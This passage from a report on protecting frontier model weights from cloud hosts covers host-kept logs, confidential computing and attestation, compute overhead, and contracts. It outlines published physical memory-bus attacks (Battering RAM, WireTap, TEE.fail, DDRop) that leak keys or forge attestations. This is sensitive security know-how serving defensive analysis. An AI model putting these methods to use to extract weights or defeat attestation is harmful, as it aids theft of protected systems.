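Microsoft replied that it followed the government's rules and had told the government about the arrangement. It said its foreign engineers had no direct access to customer data or systems, escorts received training, and requests went through an internal review process, also called Lockbox. ProPublica later reported that a security plan Microsoft had given the Defense Department mentioned escorted access but not engineers in China.

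Three days after the first article, Microsoft announced that engineers in China would no longer support the department's cloud systems. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a review, and in August he announced a formal letter of concern to Microsoft and an outside audit of the programme. In September the department barred its cloud suppliers from using staff in China for this work and tightened its rules on escorts' technical skills and on logging. That December, Congress wrote into law a ban on access from China and other hostile countries.

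An escort who cannot understand the commands he enters for a foreign engineer adds little protection, and the log would show only that a cleared American entered them. Microsoft was probably right that the foreign engineers had no direct access, but that does not solve this problem. Customers who use Access Approval or Lockbox could face the same problem. If a cloud engineer requests access to investigate a storage fault, the developer's administrator can check that the fault exists but may be unable to judge whether the engineer needs to open the weights to fix it.

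### When the host keeps the log

A log is most useful against a thief who does not control it. Most of the logs described here come from the host's own software, so they contain only what that software records. An engineer who finds an unofficial way in may leave no entry. NCC's finding that Nitro's design includes no other way in is therefore as important as its finding that Nitro logs every command. Attestation could also let a developer check which software a machine is running, including the part that writes the log.

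Someone could change or delete a log entry after it is written. According to Redford and Kuan, Nitro's log of management commands goes to a stream that the team developing Nitro also created and runs. AWS restricts access to the stream and monitors it constantly, which should catch an ordinary engineer, but AWS still controls it. Google's customers can send their Access Transparency entries to their own monitoring systems. That would have defeated the kind of tampering Nickolas Sharp carried out at Ubiquiti, because he could not have altered a copy held by another company.

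The host can also make deletions visible. It can number the log entries, or add a short mathematical fingerprint of the previous entry to each one, so that removing an entry breaks the chain. If the customer regularly receives the latest fingerprint, the host cannot rebuild the chain without being noticed. But these methods cannot reveal events the host never logged, and they do not help when logs expire, as Microsoft's did before it investigated the stolen key.

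Someone also has to read the log and know what would be unusual. The State Department did, whereas Google had evidence against Linwei Ding for many months before anyone looked at it. A developer could compare the host's entries with its own support cases and ask about any entry that cites a case it never opened. This works less well when the host starts the work itself, because Google does not share the internal ticket numbers for those investigations. The developer then sees an entry saying that an engineer was fixing something but cannot independently confirm it.

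Physical access is the largest gap. A technician who opens a server or attaches an instrument to it sends no management command and needs no Lockbox request, so the work would not appear in any of these logs. AWS's *Nitro System security in context* describes strict controls at the perimeter and entrances of AWS data centres, but NCC did not examine them. Cameras and badge readers can record who entered a building, but one employee can easily scan another's badge, as Ding's colleague did. Those records also belong to the host, and even an accurate record of who entered the room may not show what that person did to the machine.

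## Confidential inference: running a model the host cannot read

Logs and approval rules leave the weights readable in the host's memory and depend on the host to report who looked at them. Confidential computing aims to hide that memory from the host. The processor sets aside a protected area of memory, called a trusted execution environment (TEE), that even the hypervisor cannot read. The developer releases the key to its weights only after the hardware proves which program is running inside.

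*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, applies this idea to large models. Pattern Labs is a security company, since renamed Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote RAND's report on securing weights. The paper sets out design principles and risks, and does not describe a system that Anthropic had built.

### Two separate aims

Running a model in a cloud involves three parties: the model's owner, the user who sends a prompt, and the service provider that owns the machines. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want each party to be able to take part without trusting the other two. The design therefore aims to keep prompts and answers secret, as well as the model's weights and architecture.

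A system can hide either the model's weights or customers' prompts from the host without hiding both. For example, the host can decrypt prompts as usual and pass them into the TEE, so it sees the prompts but not the weights. Hosts also check prompts for abuse, as AWS does with Claude Fable 5, and this setup could protect the developer's weights without ending that monitoring.

The design assumes that an attacker controls everything outside the TEE, including the operating system, storage and network. The attacker could be a rogue engineer, an intruder or the host's own management. The weights still have to be decrypted to run the model, because computing on encrypted data is not yet fast enough for large models. The design also protects the weights only while the finished model is running, so a badly protected backup or an unprotected training cluster would be an easier target.

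### From encrypted file to running model

The weights reach the TEE in six steps:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and places the file in the host's storage. The host can copy the file but cannot use it.
2. The host starts a TEE containing a program called a loader, which will later open the weights and run the model. The hardware calculates a fingerprint of the loader, the operating system beneath it and the code that started the machine. Engineers call this step measurement.
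3. The loader creates a new pair of keys inside the TEE. Anyone can use the public key to lock a message, but only the private key, which stays in the TEE, can unlock it. The hardware then signs a document that contains the fingerprints and the public key. This document is the attestation.
4. The developer's key service checks that the signature came from genuine hardware and that the fingerprints match software the developer has approved.
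5. If both checks succeed, the key service locks the key to the weights with the TEE's public key and sends it over.
6. The loader unlocks the key, decrypts the weights inside the TEE and starts the model.

The signature is hard to forge because the signing key is part of the hardware. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, for example, the company fuses a private key into each Blackwell chip during manufacturing and never exposes it to software, firmware or the host.

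The loader contains no secrets, so the host can read its code and one loader can serve many models. The developer's permission covers one exact program, unlike the standing permission that some Bedrock customers give AWS. Being able to start that program does not let the host read what it decrypts.

### Why an altered image gets no key

Suppose a developer has audited a software image, the package of files the TEE starts from, and put its fingerprint on the approved list. An engineer at the host then adds a few lines of code to the image that would save the decrypted weights to an ordinary disk. The fingerprints below are invented and shortened.

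| | Approved image | Altered image |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | The loader that the developer audited | The same loader with a few added lines |
| Fingerprint | 7c41…e93a | d20b…5f17 |
| Is the hardware's signature valid? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the fingerprint on the approved list? | Yes | No |
| Response of the key service | Sends the key | Refuses |
| What the host ends up with | A running model whose memory it cannot read | An encrypted file |

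The signature is valid in both cases because it shows only that genuine hardware produced the report. Comparing each image's fingerprint with the approved list distinguishes the two. Changing one character of an image produces a completely different fingerprint, and the engineer cannot make the altered image report the approved fingerprint because the hardware calculates it, not the software.

He also gains nothing by starting the approved image on one machine and presenting its attestation on behalf of another machine running an altered image. The key service would encrypt its reply with the approved machine's public key, and the altered image doesn't have the private key needed to decrypt it.

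The check establishes which software is running but not whether it is secure, so an approved image with a flaw still gets the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn developers to withdraw approval from old images, especially after someone finds a flaw in one. Otherwise an attacker could start the outdated version and exploit it.

### Where to put the key service

The key service decides who can decrypt the weights, so its location matters as much as the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three locations:

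| Location | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The host's own key service, in the developer's cloud account | Often has built-in support for checking attestations | The host can technically reach the keys, and anyone who takes over the developer's account could change the access rules |
| A machine that the developer controls, possibly at another cloud | The host has no control over the rules | The developer has to build a secure key service, check attestations correctly and protect a connection across an outside network |
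| Inside the TEE | The key never leaves protected memory | Some TEEs have no permanent storage, which makes the service hard to build |

The host's own key service is the most convenient choice, but using it removes much of the protection against the host. The two companies conclude that the developer loses its assurance whenever another party controls the key service and only software rules protect the keys. For models that need SL4 or SL5 security, RAND's requirements effectively mean putting the key inside the TEE.

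The developer should also log every use of the key. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service disconnected until a machine has to load the weights. This is practical because the check normally happens only when a machine starts, not with every prompt, but a machine that fails while the key service is disconnected cannot restart until the service is back online.

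For the same reason, refusing further keys does not stop machines that are already running. It keeps new machines from opening the weights, but a developer that has lost trust in a host needs another way to shut down the old ones.

### Extending the protection to AI chips

A TEE on the main processor is not enough, because most of a large model's arithmetic runs on separate accelerator chips, such as graphics processors (GPUs). The weights have to move from the main processor to the accelerator without the host reading them on the way.

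Some accelerators can form their own TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic gave NVIDIA's Hopper-generation H100 as their example. The simplest arrangement delivers the key straight to the accelerator, so the main processor only passes along encrypted data. Alternatively, a TEE on the main processor decrypts the weights, then re-encrypts them and sends them to the accelerator. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes this kind of protected link between a virtual machine and an NVIDIA GPU.

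If the accelerator has no such support, a TEE on the main processor has to take exclusive control of it, and the hardware blocks every other program from using it. The developer can also treat the whole virtual machine, including the accelerator, as the TEE, but this brings an entire operating system into the protected area and gives an attacker more code to target. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this approach "not airtight" because the weights cross to the accelerator unencrypted. It also depends on isolating the accelerator's memory and turning off its debugging tools.

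This matters for developers that run their models on chips other than NVIDIA's. Nitro's protection for Amazon's Trainium chips, for example, comes from the server around the chip, so it seems closer to the arrangement with a trusted machine in front.

#### Many chips at once

The 2025 paper treats the accelerator as a single device and leaves the connections between accelerators out of scope. This is a large omission for a frontier model, whose weights are spread over many chips that constantly exchange results.

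NVIDIA has since filled part of the gap. Yin and Wang (2026) explain in *The Serialized Bridge* that on Hopper, a customer had to take a whole group of connected GPUs, and the connections between them were private only because nobody else was using them. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell servers can encrypt traffic among up to eight GPUs. Yin and Wang's eight B300 GPUs had a little over two terabytes of memory in total, so a model with several terabytes of weights would not fit in one such group.

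NVIDIA says its next generation, Vera Rubin NVL72, extends the protected area to a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. That should be enough to hold several terabytes. VentureBeat calls it the first platform to offer confidential computing across a whole rack.

Two weaknesses remain in the Blackwell systems that Yin and Wang tested. A customer could verify the main processor and the GPUs, but neither the host's software that manages the switches between GPUs nor the routes it had set. The GPU's own memory was isolated rather than encrypted. Isolation keeps out the host's software as well as encryption would, but it might protect less well against someone with physical access to the chip.

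### What the developer still has to trust

Confidential computing removes the host's ordinary staff and software from the list of things a developer must trust, but several others stay on it.

The developer depends on every company that makes the TEE's chips, such as Intel or AMD for the processor and NVIDIA for the GPUs. If a maker's signing keys leaked, an attacker could forge attestations. The developer may also rely on a maker's online service to check attestations. NVIDIA runs one for its GPUs, and Cohere uses Intel's.

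Attestation can show that firmware is genuine and which version it is, but not that the version is free of flaws. The developer often cannot read the code to look for them.

**The inference code.** The loader has to decrypt the weights, so a careless or malicious loader could leak them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want the model's owner and the host to share the source code, or to publish it, so that each can check it. The image also contains third-party software, such as the Linux kernel and the AI library PyTorch, and a flaw in any of it could expose the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend removing everything the model does not need.

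This advice is harder to follow for a frontier model than for a small program. Developers keep changing their serving software to make it faster, and each change produces a new fingerprint that someone must review and approve. The two companies think a well-designed loader may not need frequent changes, but the 2026 performance tests suggest that speed inside a TEE depends heavily on recent patches.

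**The build process.** Auditing source code is of little use if the finished program contains something else. Whoever builds the image from the source, or an intruder in the build system, could add a hidden function. The best remedy is a reproducible build, in which the same source always produces an identical image, so the developer and the host can each build it and compare the results. If they cannot do this, the developer can analyse the finished program, which takes more work.

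Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that if the service provider builds the image, the model's owner cannot be sure that it contains no function for revealing the weights. This problem would be central on a service like Bedrock, where AWS runs every layer. Anthropic would therefore have to build the image itself or closely check the one AWS builds.

The protection is also weaker when the host designs the security hardware. The paper lists AWS's Nitro System as an example of confidential computing, but a Nitro attestation gives less assurance about AWS as a company than one from NVIDIA or Intel would, because AWS would be vouching for itself.

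### The risks in the 2025 paper

Pattern Labs and Anthropic divide the risks into "systemic" ones, which come with the hardware and tools, and ones that a developer or host introduces by building the system badly. They describe their list as a review of the major threats rather than a full security assessment.

| Origin | Category | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic | Flaws in the TEE | A weakness in the processor's isolation, including one that needs physical access |
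| Systemic | Flaws in the accelerator | Memory that should be private but is not |
| Systemic | Vendors' supply chains | Tampering with a component before it reaches the data centre |
| Systemic | Cryptography | A broken algorithm or a leaked signing key |
| Introduced | The inference service | Bugs in the loader, unsafe settings or poorly protected traffic |
| Introduced | Preparing the weights | Loose rules on who can use the key |
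| Introduced | Development and building | A compromised computer that adds hostile code to the image |

The developer largely controls the introduced risks and can reduce them through audits, test attacks and simpler designs. For systemic risks, it mostly has to watch for news of flaws and install fixes quickly. At SL5, RAND recommends a team to search these components for unknown flaws.

Theft of encrypted weights is still a risk, because a thief could keep the file until the key leaks or the encryption fails. The stolen model would lose commercial value as newer models come out, but any danger that it could help someone build a weapon would remain.

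The Confidential Computing Consortium, the industry group whose definitions the paper uses, aims only to make reading a TEE's contents no longer "an economically or logically viable attack". For most business data, an attack that costs a few million dollars is not viable. Frontier weights are worth far more than that, so a TEE that is good enough for a bank's records may not be good enough for the weights. Researchers have also published physical attacks on TEE hardware, which matter more when the host owns the machine.

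RAND therefore asks for more than an ordinary TEE at SL4 and SL5. The TEE must protect against physical attacks, and the developer must specify, audit and sign its code in advance. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that the owner of such a model may want to isolate the weights from the start of training, so that even its employees cannot read them directly.

### What the protection costs

In the tests published so far, confidential computing slows a model down by anywhere from about 1% to more than a third. The delays come from moving commands and data across the encrypted links between chips. The arithmetic is almost unaffected. Yin and Wang, of the confidential computing company Phala, measured a standard calculation on a B300 at 99.8% of its normal speed.

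Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, traced one of these delays in detail. Each command from the main processor to a B200 GPU took about 12 microseconds longer with the protection on. In a test with a small model, the software sent about 185 commands for each step, in which the model generates the next token for every request it is handling. The prediction is then simple:

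185 commands × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds per step

The measured step grew by about half, from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds. The extra 2.28 milliseconds stays about the same when the model handles more requests at once and each step takes longer, so its share of the total falls. Software that bundles many commands into one removes most of the added time.

Traffic between GPUs is harder to speed up. On four B200s, encryption reduced the rate of the usual group exchanges by about 10%. The effect on the whole model depends on how much time it spends on these exchanges. Training involves many of them, so encryption slows training more than it slows answering prompts.

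The weights cross the slow link only when a machine loads them. Yin and Wang took 287 seconds to load an open model with 120 billion parameters on a B300 using the standard method, and 8.4 seconds using a loader they redesigned for confidential computing.

Most of the figures come from companies that sell confidential computing, including NVIDIA, Phala and Confidential.ai, which employs Asad and Grunseid. An academic study, *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), tested the older H100.

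| Source | Test conditions | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA (vendor) | B300 server, Qwen 3.5 with 397 billion parameters, patched software, 4 to 256 requests at once | 1.0% to 7.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid (vendor) | Four or eight B200s, MiniMax-M2.7 with 229 billion parameters, patched software | About 1.5% on four, 3% on eight |
| Asad and Grunseid (vendor) | One B200, Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, unpatched software | 34% to 39% |
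| Asad and Grunseid (vendor) | Eight B200s, training | 10% to 13% |
| Yin and Wang (vendor) | B300, several open models at high load | 13% to 27% |
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | H100, running a language model | 4% to 8% |

NVIDIA advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance. In its own table, only two of the fourteen measurements reached 98%, and the average loss was just under 4%. That loss is small, but the measurements cover tuned software on one server.

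Tinfoil (2026), which also sells confidential computing, reports a wider range of slowdowns on Blackwell. The delay between tokens grew by about 1% with software adapted to the protection, about 30% with ordinary software under heavy load, and more than 100% when the system handled few requests. But Yin and Wang found a loss of only 1.1% when requests arrived slowly enough to leave the machine spare capacity. Their B300 figures mostly come from single runs, and the companies' tests used different software, so small differences between the companies' results mean little.

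None of these tests covers a closed frontier model spread over several racks. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers, which they expect to be structurally harder to protect efficiently. They also assumed that the security works and measured only its overhead.

At frontier scale, even a small percentage loss is expensive. A 3% loss across the 5 gigawatts in Anthropic's agreement with Amazon would equal 150 megawatts, or about half of the Colossus 1 data centre. The protection also takes up engineers' time, because it deliberately disables some of the tools they use to find out why a model is slow. A 3% loss seems modest for protecting weights that cost far more to create, though a developer that is short of computers has reasons to hesitate.

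### Use by late 2026

The hardware is on sale, and NVIDIA has published a reference architecture that closely follows the 2025 design. It is for developers that want to run proprietary models on their customers' machines. The developer delivers the model encrypted and keeps the keys. NVIDIA says the developer releases them only after successful attestation. The customer owns the machine, so it is in the same position as a cloud host running Claude. One version uses protected virtual machines, with software from Canonical and Fortanix. Another is for Kubernetes, a common system for managing containers, and runs each group of containers in its own small protected virtual machine.

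On 21 October 2026 NVIDIA introduced Confidential Bare Metal, which extends its confidential computing to whole rented servers. 界面新闻's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) describes it as a way for frontier developers to use other companies' clouds while managing their own software. Confidential Bare Metal suits these developers better than the earlier versions because they usually rent whole machines. NVIDIA says the developer operates and verifies the environment itself, which leaves the infrastructure provider outside the trusted area.

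Google Cloud is extending its support for NVIDIA's confidential computing to machines with 72 GB300 chips. Microsoft's Azure and the neoclouds CoreWeave, Nebius and Nscale also support it in some form, 界面新闻 reports. Of Anthropic's hosts, Google and Microsoft are among the named supporters, but Amazon, SpaceX and Fluidstack are not. The list may be incomplete, and a cloud's support does not mean that any particular developer uses it.

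Cohere sells an encrypted version of Model Vault, its service for running models on dedicated machines. A customer's software checks the attestation before sending a prompt and does not connect if the code differs from the expected version. Cohere promises that neither the cloud provider nor its own staff can read prompts or answers. It makes no such promise about weights, although the same hardware should make them difficult for the cloud provider to read. Cohere plans to add Confidential Bare Metal to the service.

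The largest announced use is also meant to protect users' data rather than model weights. According to NVIDIA, Apple is expanding Private Cloud Compute, which handles Apple Intelligence requests too demanding for a phone, onto NVIDIA hardware at Google Cloud. This suggests that Apple considers the technology ready for a demanding service.

The clearest case of a frontier developer protecting weights this way is SpaceXAI, which is also one of Anthropic's hosts. NVIDIA lists SpaceXAI as using NVIDIA confidential computing with Dell on Blackwell GPUs to protect proprietary weights on business customers' premises. NVIDIA does not identify the model or say how many customers are involved. The deployment shows that SpaceXAI knows how to protect its own weights on someone else's machines. It is not public whether Claude has the same protection on SpaceXAI's machines.

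Assessments from within the field still treat confidential computing as something to work towards. *AI Security Priorities*, an agenda published in July 2026, ranks it fourth in importance and describes it as a solution that labs and governments "could turn to". It adds that a production-ready system must protect the prompts, weights, computation and answers together, which takes more than running a model in a TEE.

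There appears to be no public confirmation that Anthropic or OpenAI runs its frontier models this way across its hosts. Confidential computing is not among the ten notable controls that Anthropic listed in February and again in August 2026, though it did not present either list as complete. The closest public evidence for Claude is AWS's statement that attestation backs the services that handle weights on Bedrock. The statement does not identify who checks the attestation or who holds the key. If AWS does both, this may protect Claude well against AWS's engineers, but it gives Anthropic little protection against AWS itself.

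## Published attacks on confidential computing by someone who holds the machine

Confidential computing is supposed to hide weights even from the company that operates the machine. In 2025 and 2026, academic researchers published four attacks that broke this protection on servers to which they had physical access. The attacks affect Intel and AMD processors, and neither company promises protection against this kind of tampering. A developer still has to account for it, because the host always has physical access to the machine.

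### Four attacks in a year

All four attacks use a small device attached to a server's memory. They target Intel's SGX, which protects a single program, and Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which each protect a whole virtual machine. DDR4 is the older generation of server memory, and DDR5 is the current one.

| Attack | Researchers | What it affects | Guarantee that failed | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
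| Battering RAM, September 2025 | KU Leuven, University of Birmingham | SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Secrecy and integrity of memory | Under $50 |
| WireTap, October 2025 | Georgia Tech, Purdue | SGX with DDR4, on third-generation Intel Xeon processors | Secrecy of memory, including keys behind attestation | About $1,000 |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Georgia Tech, Purdue, the company Synkhronix | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Secrecy of memory; truth of Intel's attestation | Under $1,000 |
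| DDRop, September 2026 | KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University, Google | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Integrity of memory; on TDX also secrecy and the truth of attestation | $159 in parts |

Battering RAM came from Jesse De Meulemeester, Jo Van Bulck and colleagues, who had published a related attack, BadRAM, in 2024. According to KU Leuven, Intel and AMD fixed BadRAM with software updates, but no update can fix Battering RAM because the weakness is in the hardware. The university also said the attack leaves no trace. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Battering RAM lets an attacker corrupt encrypted memory or replay old contents.

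The WireTap attack extracted cryptographic keys by observing memory traffic (Underhill, *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness*, 2025). Its team then extended the method to current servers. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000, and that hobbyists could build one for less than $1,000. The researchers tested fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 processors. Intel's security notice, also titled *TEE.fail* (2025), lists fourth-generation Xeon and the newer Xeon 6 as well.

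The low prices matter most for a rogue technician, who might have $159 to spend but not $170,000. They make little difference to a host's management or a foreign state, because either sum is trivial to them compared with the value of a frontier model.

TEE.fail requires control of the operating system's kernel as well as physical access to the server, according to *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025). *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) likewise assumes an attacker who controls the host's software and can make one brief visit to the machine, after which the rest of the attack runs in software. Separating the duties of technicians and engineers therefore still helps, except against the host's management.

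The attacks are evidence about a safeguard that developers may rely on, but they don't demonstrate the theft of a frontier model. The researchers did not try to steal a large model's weights, and the attacks target the main processor's memory, whereas most of the weights are in GPU memory while a model runs. The Hacker News (2025) reported that there was no evidence of anyone using TEE.fail outside a laboratory, although an attack that leaves no trace could easily go unnoticed.

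### What fast memory encryption gave up

Server TEEs have to encrypt huge amounts of memory without slowing the processor much. Intel's SGX for personal computers protected much less memory, but it varied the encryption with every write, so the same data looked different each time. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel weakened the encryption in the move to server hardware to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte.

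The encryption on current servers is deterministic, so the same data at the same address produces the same encrypted result until the key changes. An observer can't read a value directly but can see when it repeats. If the data has only a few possible values, the repetitions may be enough to reveal it. WireTap and TEE.fail exploited this weakness.

Current server TEEs also lack freshness, the assurance that the processor is reading the latest version of its data. Old encrypted data still decrypts, so the processor cannot detect a missing update. DDRop exploits this by dropping some updates.

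Guaranteeing freshness takes storage and slows reads because the processor has to keep a version number for every block of memory and check it whenever it reads that block. With blocks of 64 bytes, a common size, 512 megabytes contain about 8 million blocks and 1 terabyte contains about 17 billion. That is far too many version numbers to store on the processor, so most would have to go in ordinary memory, where they would need protection too. Each check would then require extra memory accesses.

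Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update cannot change the encryption in existing processors, so they expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

### Why a false attestation is worse than a leaked page

Computers usually manage memory in pages, which are typically 4 kilobytes each. A model with 4 terabytes of weights fills about a billion pages, so someone who reads one page has about a billionth of the model. A false attestation could expose the whole model, because the key service could then send the decryption key to a host that already has the encrypted weights.

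An attacker who reads a single page of memory can still do serious damage if the page contains a key. Chuang and colleagues extracted a key from one machine on Secret, a blockchain network that uses SGX to keep transactions private. They used it to obtain the master key that all the network's validating machines shared. A developer can limit this kind of damage by using different keys for different hosts.

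TEE.fail exposed a key that Intel's attestation system uses to certify its machines. The researchers took the key from a machine with Intel's highest status, "UpToDate", which is supposed to mean that the machine has all current fixes. Refusing outdated machines therefore would not have helped. With the key, the researchers could sign false attestation reports for software running without protection.

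The researchers also passed NVIDIA's check while running GPU work outside any TEE, by presenting a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. They demonstrated this on applications built with dstack, a toolkit from the confidential computing company Phala. On AMD's processors, they extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine.

On Intel TDX, DDRop produces a false report without stealing a signing key. De Meulemeester and colleagues replaced the recorded fingerprint of a virtual machine they controlled with that of a trusted one. Intel's hardware then signed the false record, and their machine passed the fingerprint check that key release depends on.

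The researchers also read the memory of another virtual machine on the same server, but only in TDX's default mode, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). TDX's optional mode with stronger integrity checks would have prevented this, but not the forged attestation, which matters more for a developer's keys.

### What the chip makers promise

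Intel said TEE.fail did not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD took the same view in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and planned no mitigations. It gave the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, its notice on the Battering RAM team's findings. Both companies expect the data centre to keep attackers away from the hardware. After Battering RAM, Intel urged customers to protect their machines physically, according to SecurityWeek. The DDRop researchers informed Intel and AMD in advance and coordinated publication with them.

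The chip makers' position is reasonable for many customers. A hospital that rents a few servers probably has more to fear from stolen passwords or a hostile program than from a cloud company tampering with its memory, and confidential computing still protects against the first two. Intel and AMD had also published the limits of their products before these attacks. In June 2025, Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues warned in *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* that users had to trust the place where a machine stood, because both companies excluded sophisticated physical attacks.

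Critics reply that customers buy confidential computing to avoid having to trust the operator. Schneier, a prominent security writer, rejected the need for physical access as an excuse because he thinks secure enclaves, another name for TEEs, should withstand exactly this threat. De Meulemeester and colleagues list several parties who could get to a server: a technician or contractor with access to the racks, someone who tampers with parts before delivery, and a government that compels access. Some of them work for the host, and it cannot reliably exclude them all.

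Part of the disagreement comes from how companies sell the technology. An Ars Technica article reposted by Wombatech (2025) blames "exaggerated promises and misconceptions" among companies that use TEEs. A promise to hide data "even from the cloud provider" is accurate for the provider's software and most of its engineers, but misleading if a customer takes it to include the provider's management, which can send someone to open the server.

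For developers of frontier models, the critics have the better argument. If a developer is worried about its host as a company, relying on the data centre's security means relying on the host's own guards, cameras and badge readers. The chip makers also offer less physical protection than RAND requires from SL4 upwards. Intel and AMD designed TDX and SEV-SNP to stop some simple physical attacks, such as removing memory chips and reading their data, but neither company promises to stop the kind that these researchers carried out.

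In December 2025 AMD released updates against another physical attack on SEV-SNP, even though the attack fell outside the product's threat model, as *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* notes. AMD could repair that flaw in firmware, which suggests that the companies' willingness to fix such flaws depends partly on whether they can do so without designing a new processor.

### Remedies that exist and remedies still on paper

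| Remedy | Available in late 2026 | Still a proposal or prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger memory protection | TDX's optional integrity mode; tamper-resistant AMD chips for other uses | Encryption with freshness for a terabyte of server memory |
| Attestation tied to an owner or place | AMD's certificates for cloud companies; the first tool for Intel's equivalent | Data Center Execution Assurance; TEE Anchor |
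| Tamper-evident enclosures | Sealed modules that store small numbers of keys | Sealed racks of AI servers |
| Inspection by someone other than the host | A shared register of machines, used mainly by blockchain projects | Regular inspection of the machines that run frontier models |

#### Stronger memory protection

Better encryption would be the most direct remedy, since it would protect the data no matter who owned the building. Chuang and colleagues call for more research into encryption that covers large memories without giving up the older safeguards. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix. Even after chip makers design one, hosts will need years to replace their servers.

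In response to Battering RAM, Intel pointed to a memory encryption feature on some Xeon processors that can give additional protection. TDX uses that feature, but TEE.fail and DDRop both broke TDX. In November 2026 AMD announced chips that resist sophisticated physical attacks, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*. These chips belong to its Versal line for embedded systems, not its EPYC line for servers, so they don't protect cloud customers today.

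#### Proving where a machine is

Ordinary attestation identifies the software on a machine but not the machine's location. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and colleagues showed a related weakness in the protocol that links attestation to an encrypted connection. A customer could check a genuine server and then unknowingly send data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of making the link, and none prevented this, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The flaw affected Meta's system for processing WhatsApp messages privately.

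Several schemes add a second certificate from the organisation that manages the machine. In TEE Anchor, the organisation signs the unique identifier of each of its processors. A customer first checks the usual attestation, then compares the identifier in that attestation with the one in the organisation's certificate. If an attacker uses his own processor, the identifiers don't match. The organisation can also withdraw a certificate when it sells a machine or discovers a compromise, without waiting for the chip maker.

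AMD already offers cloud companies a signing key that ties an attestation to the company. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines Intel's version as a signed statement that a specific machine belongs to a named owner. Intel has released the first version of its endorsement tool, which so far extracts the identifiers, according to Benny_Intel, a moderator on the company's forum. Each scheme covers only its own maker's processors.

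*Proof of Cloud* (2025), by Rezabek, Mahhouk and colleagues, describes Data Center Execution Assurance, a scheme that combines the chip maker's attestation with evidence from the data centre operator, often through a separate security chip. Flashbots' *Mind The Gap* also promotes the scheme. Flashbots has a direct interest in a solution because it helped to create BuilderNet, a blockchain service whose guarantees TEE.fail broke. Sakurai, who works for a confidential computing company, criticises the scheme because the additional chip takes 300 to 550 milliseconds to respond, while every step in his prototype takes less than 10. This delay hardly matters for model weights, because the check usually happens only when a machine starts.

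These certificates help against someone who moves the work to a machine outside the data centre, but not against an attacker inside it. Sakurai explicitly excludes anyone who can physically reach the organisation's own machines, and leaves the organisation to protect those machines. If the host is the suspected thief, its certificate only confirms that the host has the machine.

#### Seals and outside inspectors

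Someone other than the host has to check the hardware to close that gap. Several independent organisations jointly manage the Proof of Cloud Alliance's signed register, which links processors to their locations. A machine enters the register only after costly checks and a majority vote. The checks can include members inspecting the machine in person and attaching tamper-evident radio beacons. According to Chuang and colleagues, several blockchain projects are adopting location checks or lists of approved processors. There is no public evidence that a frontier developer has used a similar system to protect its weights.

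An inspection shows the state of a machine only on the day of the visit. De Meulemeester and colleagues write that someone can install their device in minutes, so a host would have plenty of time to do so between annual inspections. A seal would let the next inspector see whether anyone had opened the machine since the last visit. Banks rely on sealed modules that erase their keys when someone tampers with them. Those modules are small and rarely need repair, but a data centre with hundreds of thousands of processors needs new parts all the time, and each repair would break a seal for a legitimate reason.

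An independent inspector would therefore have to watch the repairs or approve the new seals. That would be expensive, but it would give the developer evidence that did not come from the host alone. The developer would also have to negotiate a contract that lets its inspectors enter the host's building.

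## Contracts between developer and host: Microsoft with OpenAI and with G42

Inspectors can enter a host's building only if the host has agreed to let them in. These agreements are usually private, but Microsoft and OpenAI have published the main terms of theirs, and CoreWeave, which rents out machines for AI, has filed redacted contracts with the US securities regulator. Microsoft is an unusual host because it also holds a licence to OpenAI's models, so it can use some of the weights for its own purposes, while other hosts only run them on OpenAI's behalf.

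### What Microsoft's licence covers

In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised as a public benefit corporation, and Microsoft ended up with a stake of about 27%, worth roughly $135 billion. Microsoft (2025) set out the companies' new agreement at the same time, and Microsoft (2026) announced an amendment the following April. Several terms depend on artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly AI that can match people at most tasks. If OpenAI declares that it has built AGI, a panel of independent experts must verify the claim.

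| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Models and products | Rights through 2032, including models built after AGI | Licence through 2032, no longer exclusive |
| Confidential research methods | Rights through 2030, or until the panel verifies AGI if that is sooner | Not mentioned |
| Model weights | Named as something other than research; Microsoft keeps its rights to them | Not mentioned |
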